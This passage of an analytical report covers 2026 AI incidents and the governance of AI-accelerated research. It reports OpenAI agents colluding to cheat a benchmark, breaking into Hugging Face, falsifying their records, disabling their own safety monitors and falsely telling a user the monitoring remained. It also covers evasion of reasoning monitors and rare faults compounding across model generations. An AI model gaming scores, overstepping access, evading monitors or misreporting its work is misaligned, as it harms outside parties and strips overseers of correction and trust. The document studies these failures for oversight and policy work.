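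These models are now old. The agents in July built up a detailed picture of how the scoring worked, which went further than recognising a test. Their instructions had already made it obvious that they were being tested. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning metagaming. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gives separate examples of "oversight gaming" and of reasoning that counts only as metagaming. The distinction is useful because an agent can reason about how it is scored without cheating.

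Measured rates of cheating are also likely to be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a monitor to detect cheating in its own tests and treats the results as a lower bound because the monitor may miss cases. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. As in July, a persistent model had been given an impossible task, but this time at a different organisation.

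### Two agents that weakened their monitors

After July, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its agents. On 20 October it described two agents that had weakened this monitoring during routine programming work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the first switched off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair on 3 October. A user had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. The second removed a program's monitoring while moving it, to match the version it was copying from, and then told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

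Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI says the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. It says this may be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off.

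Unlike in the July cases, the agents had no known score to gain. They could also turn off the new monitoring that covered them, so it was not an external correction as defined earlier.

### Reading the reasoning

Nearly everything known about the agents' motives in July comes from their visible reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, which an evaluator with the full record could also have read. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this openness may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning.

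OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, but a written plan to attack another company is about the easiest thing for a monitor to detect.

Later models may be harder to catch. In September, OpenAI reported that models in the Astra class could evade its reasoning monitors, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and said that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be right, but the second comes from a kind of test that becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. Despite this overall improvement, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra,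 that same month after alignment tests.

The problem may not be limited to one company. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for UK AISI, draws on 25 expert interviews to map ways AI systems could become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident.

If models could solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, a monitor would have only their actions to judge. That ability might grow with better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, a company could not keep reasoning readable just by being careful in the later stages, and making models more capable would also make monitoring less effective.

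### Persistence, scores or intent

There are three main explanations for what the agents did, and they can overlap.

Over-persistence, in which an agent keeps working towards its task after it should have stopped, explains much about the July incident. The 198 of 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning drove the incident. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. In October, both agents were finishing ordinary jobs. But persistence alone does not explain why an agent would deny having removed a monitor, unless it had lost track of its own work. Over-persistence is also harmful, since the damage to Hugging Face was the same whether or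 not the agents intended it.

The idea that the agents had learned to pursue high scores fits the details of July better. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, had become more frequent, and that training had then reinforced it. The agents tried to deceive whatever they thought would affect their score. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their records were always thinking of the automatic scorer, never a person.

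That explanation does not account for all of the behaviour either, because agents repeatedly gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score had little reason to do this. One agent still had a large budget when others pressed it to end its run as an experiment. It reasoned that its prospects were already poor and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams, and the same training may have taught them to help their peers.

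An agent would show something closer to intent if it treated human oversight as an obstacle and acted to get round it in many different situations. Several facts support this interpretation. Agents often wrote that the attack was unauthorised or unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began joined in. Some put harmless-looking labels on malicious changes to Hugging Face's code. Of the roughly 1,300 agents whose records the researchers studied, between three and six considered alerting a human, and none did.

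Other facts count against the idea that the agents were committed as a group to defeating human oversight. The researchers found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. A few agents refused to take part. When one proposed e-mailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent complied.

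The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, which weakens the evidence on this point. Its accounts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they described. In one case it did not state explicitly that a false label was deceptive, and a second copy's review suggested that the first may have made the incident sound too worrying. This is the shared blind spot that Gong and colleagues warn about. The researchers did not catch the model lying but are not confident that they would have. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although the researchers agreed to the questions and stand by their conclusions.

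On balance, the best explanation for the July incidents is that the agents had learned to pursue scores, and that their persistence and the influence of other agents made this worse. Two brief accounts of agents with no obvious score to pursue are too little evidence to explain the October cases.

### What would tell them apart

Each explanation predicts something different, so experiments could separate them:

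- If the problem is over-persistence, agents should behave much better when they can report a task as impossible without penalty.
- If it is the pursuit of scores, their behaviour should follow what they believe about the scorer. Agents told truthfully that nobody checks their method should submit the calculated flag and stop, and agents with no score at stake should lose interest in cheating.
- If it is closer to intent, agents should weaken monitoring even when it does not get in the way of their task, and more often when they have something to hide. False denials should be more common when the user has no means of checking.

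OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that the behavior is more a habit that depends on the setting than a fixed aim. But a model that behaved well whenever it seemed to be in public use would produce the same result, so the test needs to be repeated in settings that the model cannot easily tell apart.

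Training records would help too, because they can show whether a behaviour became more common after training rewarded it. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them. METR's work at OpenAI did not cover the role of training. The researchers also could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred even its own staff from accessing it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevents the experiments that would best explain its behaviour. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

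### Who noticed, and how late

People noticed parts of the problem several times before anyone understood it. The dates come from OpenAI's two accounts and from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
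| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, and resumed testing two days later |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected an intruder | It shut the agents out and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose they were |
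| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests, linked them to the break-in on 20 July and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI took about eight weeks from its team's first observation to understand what was happening, and nine days to learn that its agents had broken into another company. It told the public on 21 July. In June, the responders had the evidence and the power to stop the test, but no rule required them to. In the authorization experiment, too, faulty programs had been detected but not removed, so they kept running.

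Hugging Face's lockout came closest to an external correction, because the agents had no say in it and it did not rely on their reports. The attack was already fading by then. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The researchers do not know why, so the most effective interruption of the attack may have been accidental.

Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither had the customer of another cloud company whose system the agents used as a base. Whichever explanation of the agents' behaviour is right, OpenAI chose to train the agents to persist, give them tasks that some could not solve, and run them without its reasoning monitors. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

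OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test in June. But it only works if staff receive the alert, and the agent in the first October case had switched off alerts to the security team.

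Outsiders have continued to find problems. On 3 August, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope of a security test that began on 25 July. OpenAI discovered the second October case on 6 October and published both cases two weeks later. In the second case, a user who asked the agent and believed its answer would have wrongly thought the monitor was still running.

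## AI research at Anthropic: AI that speeds up the making of AI

Companies also deliberately let AI agents change company systems, including those that produce the next model. Anthropic uses its Claude models to write most of its code and run many of its experiments. Better models speed up this work, which in turn leads to better models. People do less of the work each year, but they still choose the goals and judge the results, so the loop is only partly closed.

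### What Claude does and what people still do

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how AI is speeding up AI development in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

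In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated how much producing eight times as much code raises a researcher's overall productivity. In the simplest version of his model, someone who spends a share $\beta$ of their time coding, and whose coding becomes $g$ times faster, becomes $g^\beta$ times as productive. If coding takes a third of their time and becomes eight times faster, they become $8^{1/3}=2$ times as productive. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

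Human review of code has become a bottleneck. If engineers add eight times as much code and spend no more time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change too. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. That makes it a useful extra check but a poor replacement for human review. People wrote the code with those bugs, so the estimate is also weak evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in its own code.

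Claude also judged some of the evidence in the article. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. In a second test, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest a better next step. The Claude judge preferred suggestions from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those from Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in 64%. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results are stronger evidence that the models are improving than that their judgement is better than researchers'.

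Timing how fast code runs gives a more independent result. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the faster code must still pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its products 52 times faster.

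### An experiment in AI safety research

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents' score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

$$\frac{\text{result}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

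The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, closing 23% of the gap would give a score of 64.6%, and closing 97% would give 79.4%.

Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with one another. But they had ten times as much working time as the two researchers would have had working 40 hours each.

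The agents were very good at raising their score, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which is much of the work in a field where nobody agrees on how to measure success. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so a high score on small models was an unreliable guide to what would work on large ones.

### METR's assessment

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the findings, reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train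 models.

The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

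METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in speed. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without its help would be 1.2 units a year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI influenced its start in late 2025.

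Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone are consistent with a single jump and no other change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

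METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. The company had a financial interest in evidence of rapid progress, although that evidence could also bring stricter regulation. The investigators do not seem to have expected the result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had predicted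 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain, and any estimate of AI's share of it is an informed guess. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

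### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to double the total from two to four. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output with the same computing power takes $3^2=9$ times the labour.

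Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates the required increase in labour at four to nine times, then raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, but METR's own research has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimate is also sensitive to the starting figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives 1.8 times for algorithms and 3.2 times for labour, before allowing for harder ideas.

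### Research without human direction

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues also tested how well AI does research alone, by giving agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. According to Salvaggio, the agents did not take feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed.

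These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because a company can double its pace using models that do open-ended research badly on their own if its researchers supply the ideas and the models build and test them quickly. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. The test by Kirgis and colleagues was small, and companies have since released stronger models, so it is not good evidence of a lasting limit.

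Salvaggio makes a broader argument against expecting an explosion. Developers now train models heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check, which helps to explain their rapid progress in mathematics and coding. That progress does not mean the models are improving at choosing questions or recognising dead ends. Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model can supply the variety that research needs. Without new information from outside, the copies may keep recycling their own output and converge on the same ideas.

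This is a good objection to a sealed loop, and research on model collapse supports it. But Anthropic's loop is not sealed, because it takes in experimental results, users' reactions and researchers' ideas. In their survey, Chen and colleagues say that the sceptics' case includes the strongest formal results in the field, but conclude that none of these results limits what bounded self-improvement can achieve with human direction.

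Favaro and Clark expect something like this combination. They argue that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

### When each gain speeds up the next

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI doing a larger share of the work does not by itself show that improvement is recursive. A tool that doubled everyone's productivity and then never improved would speed up the work only once.

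A simple growth model shows when a recursive process would speed up. Let $r$ be the number of times capability doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Suppose also that AI does the research, so that the effort available each month rises in proportion to capability. Then:

1. To double capability, total effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$.
2. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the one before.
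3. Capability has doubled in the meantime, so effort accumulates twice as fast.

The time needed for each doubling, compared with the one before, is

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

| $r$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 20 months |
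| 1 | The same | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 59 months |

With $r=1.5$, the total time for any number of doublings stays below $6/(1-0.794)$, or about 29 months. If the assumptions held exactly, capability would become infinite at that point. Since that is impossible, one of them must fail before then, but a great deal could change first. With $r=0.7$, AI keeps improving and helping with research, but progress slows because new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The threshold of 1 plays the same role here as in Burtsev's reproduction number.

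METR's estimate does not determine $r$, because a doubled pace over one year could be a one-time boost or the start of a continuing acceleration. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. For that to happen, returns to research would have to stay high and nothing else could hold the process back.

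### Computing power and other bottlenecks

The growth model above assumes that research needs only labour, which AI can supply. If experiments also need computing power, and the amount is fixed, research effort no longer doubles when capability does. If $\alpha$ is the weight of labour in research, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-\alpha}$ times as long as the last. With Cotra's equal weights, $\alpha=0.5$, and the optimistic $r=1.5$ gives 1.12, so progress slows. Progress would speed up only if $r$ were above 2. A company can avoid the slowdown by buying more computing power, but then the pace depends on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

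Steps that AI does not speed up can also limit the whole process. If AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes

$$\frac{1}{0.2+0.8/10}\approx3.6$$

times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, and Favaro and Clark use it to explain why code review now holds Anthropic back. A company can often clear one bottleneck and move on to the next. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks that METR examined.

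Some bottlenecks are also safeguards. Having a person approve each change slows research down, but that person may be the only check the AI cannot alter. As everything else gets faster, keeping that check means giving up more speed.

### How a rare fault could spread

Favaro and Clark warn that rare cases of misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. For example, a model that occasionally games its tests might help write the next model's tests and leave out a case it would have failed. The next model could then have the same fault in a stronger form, pass the weaker tests, and do more of the work of building its own successor.

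A fault that affects one action in 10,000 would affect about one in ten if its rate doubled in each of ten generations. Even at the original rate, agents that took a million actions a day would make 100 such mistakes. But a fault's rate need not double. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, student models inherited only part of their teacher's misalignment, so selection or weaker checks would have to strengthen a fault for it to grow. Researchers have observed the separate steps in small experiments, but nobody has shown the full chain across several generations of a company's models.

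Faster development makes faults harder to catch. If each doubling in the growth model is a new generation and $r=1.5$, the sixth generation takes 1.9 months, so a two-month safety review would finish after the next model was ready. People may also lose track of their own work. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

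The same process could instead make AI safer. Favaro and Clark hope that well-aligned models with good research judgement would solve safety problems that people have not or, failing that, would be wise enough to stop development. The experiment with weak supervisors offers some support for this hope, since the agents worked on a safety problem and closed far more of the gap than the researchers did.

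However, many important safety questions lack the kind of numerical score that problem had. No program can check whether a model would stay honest in a situation nobody has thought of. AI may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research. If it made capability research twice as fast and safety research 1.2 times as fast, a year would bring two years' worth of new capabilities and about 14 months' worth of safety work. METR's planned check of Anthropic's computing power would have shown how far the company was using its resources to offset such a gap.

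The hope also depends on the model being well aligned at the start. A misaligned model could produce safety research that looks convincing but leaves its own misalignment uncorrected, so people would need to verify the results without relying on the model. Favaro and Clark expect human work to shift towards this kind of verification. They concede that people may fail to build tools that show whether alignment is getting better or worse.

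### Who may decide to start?

Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead. Conitzer also uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to analyse whether to start the process when another party faces the same decision.

An example with invented numbers shows why the other party matters. Two companies can each start or wait. If both wait, each gets 7. If only one starts and all goes well, it gets 10 and its rival gets 2. If both start and all goes well, each gets 6. Each start carries a separate risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A company can then expect, on average:

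| Risk per start | Both wait | It starts alone | Its rival starts alone | Both start | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.8 | Start, whatever the rival does |
| 40% | 7 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Do the same as the rival |
| 70% | 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Wait, whatever the rival does |

At a risk of 20%, both companies start and each expects 3.8, although both would have been better off waiting. At 40%, each will wait if it can be sure the other is waiting too, so a reliable way to check would be enough to prevent the race. If the companies disagree about the risk, the more optimistic one in effect decides for both, because a company that believes the risk is 20% will start, and a rival that believes it is 40% then does better by starting as well.

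Anthropic's stated position is close to the middle row. Favaro and Clark ask for the option to slow down or pause, which is weaker than the industry-wide pause that Fortune (2026) reported the company was urging. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They argue that a company that stopped alone would mainly change who was in the lead.

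Such an agreement would be hard to enforce. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many other uses, and a developer that cheated could take the lead while the others waited. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that countries can verify limits on a complex technology, but such verification systems took decades to build. Anthropic's promise depends on a means of verification that does not exist, so it does little to constrain the company for now. Every company can also argue that a rival will go ahead anyway, and if they all act on that argument, they will end up in the race they say they want to avoid.

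The table covers only the two companies, but a disaster would also affect billions of people who had no part in the choice. Companies have some claim to be heard, because they built the systems, understand them best, and can point to real harms from delay, such as medicines that arrive later. But that doesn't give them the right to impose a serious risk on everyone else. Societies usually leave decisions about shared dangers to governments that people can vote out, and some US lawmakers want to ban recursive self-improvement altogether. A single government can't fully solve the problem, because its decision would put people in other countries at risk and it has rivals of its own.

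The people who decide need to see the evidence. Anthropic has a plausible reason to withhold details from competitors, but that reason does not apply to officials who can keep the details secret. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company. Favaro and Clark also want people outside AI companies to take part in the discussion, though this would not give them the power to stop anything.

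There may also be no single moment when anyone decides to start. Claude's share of Anthropic's new code went from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months, through many small choices that each made sense to the people involved. A rule requiring permission to start would need a visible trigger, such as the first model whose training and tests an AI designed without human approval. Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause would likewise have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who judges whether those conditions are met.

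## Company safety frameworks: thresholds for AI that improves AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined a threshold at which AI's contribution to AI research calls for extra safeguards. These thresholds are the closest thing the industry has to a trigger for slowing down. But each company wrote its own definition, can change it, and decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold.

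### How each company draws the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, has a threshold for automated research and development. Either of two conditions is enough to meet it. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

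- Overall capabilities are improving at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or Anthropic expects that they soon will.
- That pace is also at least twice the fastest that Anthropic saw over three or more model generations before AI contributed much.
- Automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

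"Twice as fast" means two years' worth of progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain ($9\times9$) in a year, rather than an 18-fold one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for AI that improves AI, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) for several months. At four weeks per generation, three more generations could arrive during a three-month wait to confirm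 the speed-up.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Twice the earlier pace | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months (Critical) | Substantially above the historical pace |
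| Ability | Replaces all research staff | Superhuman research scientist (Critical) | Replaces any team that improves AI |
| What follows | Work on security, logging and alignment, and sometimes outside review | Safeguards before deployment (High) and also during development (Critical) | Stronger security and a review of the case for safety |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Company governance bodies |
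| Who can change the rule | Board, after consulting the company's trust | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

These differences make the thresholds hard to compare. A company whose progress had doubled could exceed Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Some of the terms are also vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines a "superhuman research-scientist" or the safeguards that would meet its Critical standard.

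### Anthropic's threshold in practice

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but thought the company's risk report did not establish this. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and it counted one missing answer as a no. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

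The next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covered the models the company had on 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

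METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year rather than 81-fold. The estimate is also too close to 2 to show whether the true factor is above or below it. If the error around 1.97 is symmetric, with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true factor is above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

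METR could rate the July models as low risk and still think they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, because a warning is only useful if it comes before models become dangerous.

Anthropic moved closer to METR's view in early November, in the documents for its share offering. Cotra quotes the company as telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and argues, based on METR's estimate of acceleration, that Anthropic has already met it.

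This is plausible but not certain. METR mainly compares with the average earlier pace, whereas the policy refers to the fastest extended pace before AI contributed much. If the fastest pace was 20% above the average, METR's main figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

When the evidence is this uncertain, whether a threshold counts as met depends on where the burden of proof lies. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. Under the current version, the company treats the research threshold as met if it determines that one of the conditions holds. A company that found it plausible that it had crossed the threshold could hardly have made the case that the 2024 version required.

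Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself, rewriting the policy in February 2026 and revising the threshold's definition in April and July. The July revision covers cases where AI contributes a great deal but the overall pace of progress stays the same. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that progress would fall from 10 points a year to 4 without AI, and AI keeps it at 10. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would be otherwise, but Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration.

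Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress may not accelerate. That makes sense for predicting an intelligence explosion, but it is less helpful for noticing how much the company depends on its models. In this example, AI would be contributing most of the progress and could pass its faults on to the next generation. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

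### What crossing the threshold would change

Anthropic would not be obliged to stop if it declared the threshold crossed, though it might have been under the first version of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans, which it intends to follow whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

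For models over the threshold, Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security projects, systematic alignment tests, and complete logs of critical development work. AI would search these logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Under the more demanding industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, whether by design or by accident. Because AI may by then produce much of the safety analysis, the developer should also consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

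The policy requires outside review only if a risk report covers a model over the threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's board, can also request a review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. METR's reviews of that report therefore went beyond what the policy required.

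Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a model over the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It would then wait until it matched them.

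Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and inform the board and the trust afterwards.

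OpenAI made a similar exception earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the April 2025 revision, the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Exceptions like these protect a company from losing its place to a reckless competitor, but they also mean that one company's decision to release a model can loosen the rules at another.

### Evaluators inside the companies

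Independent evaluators gained much better access during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for METR, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

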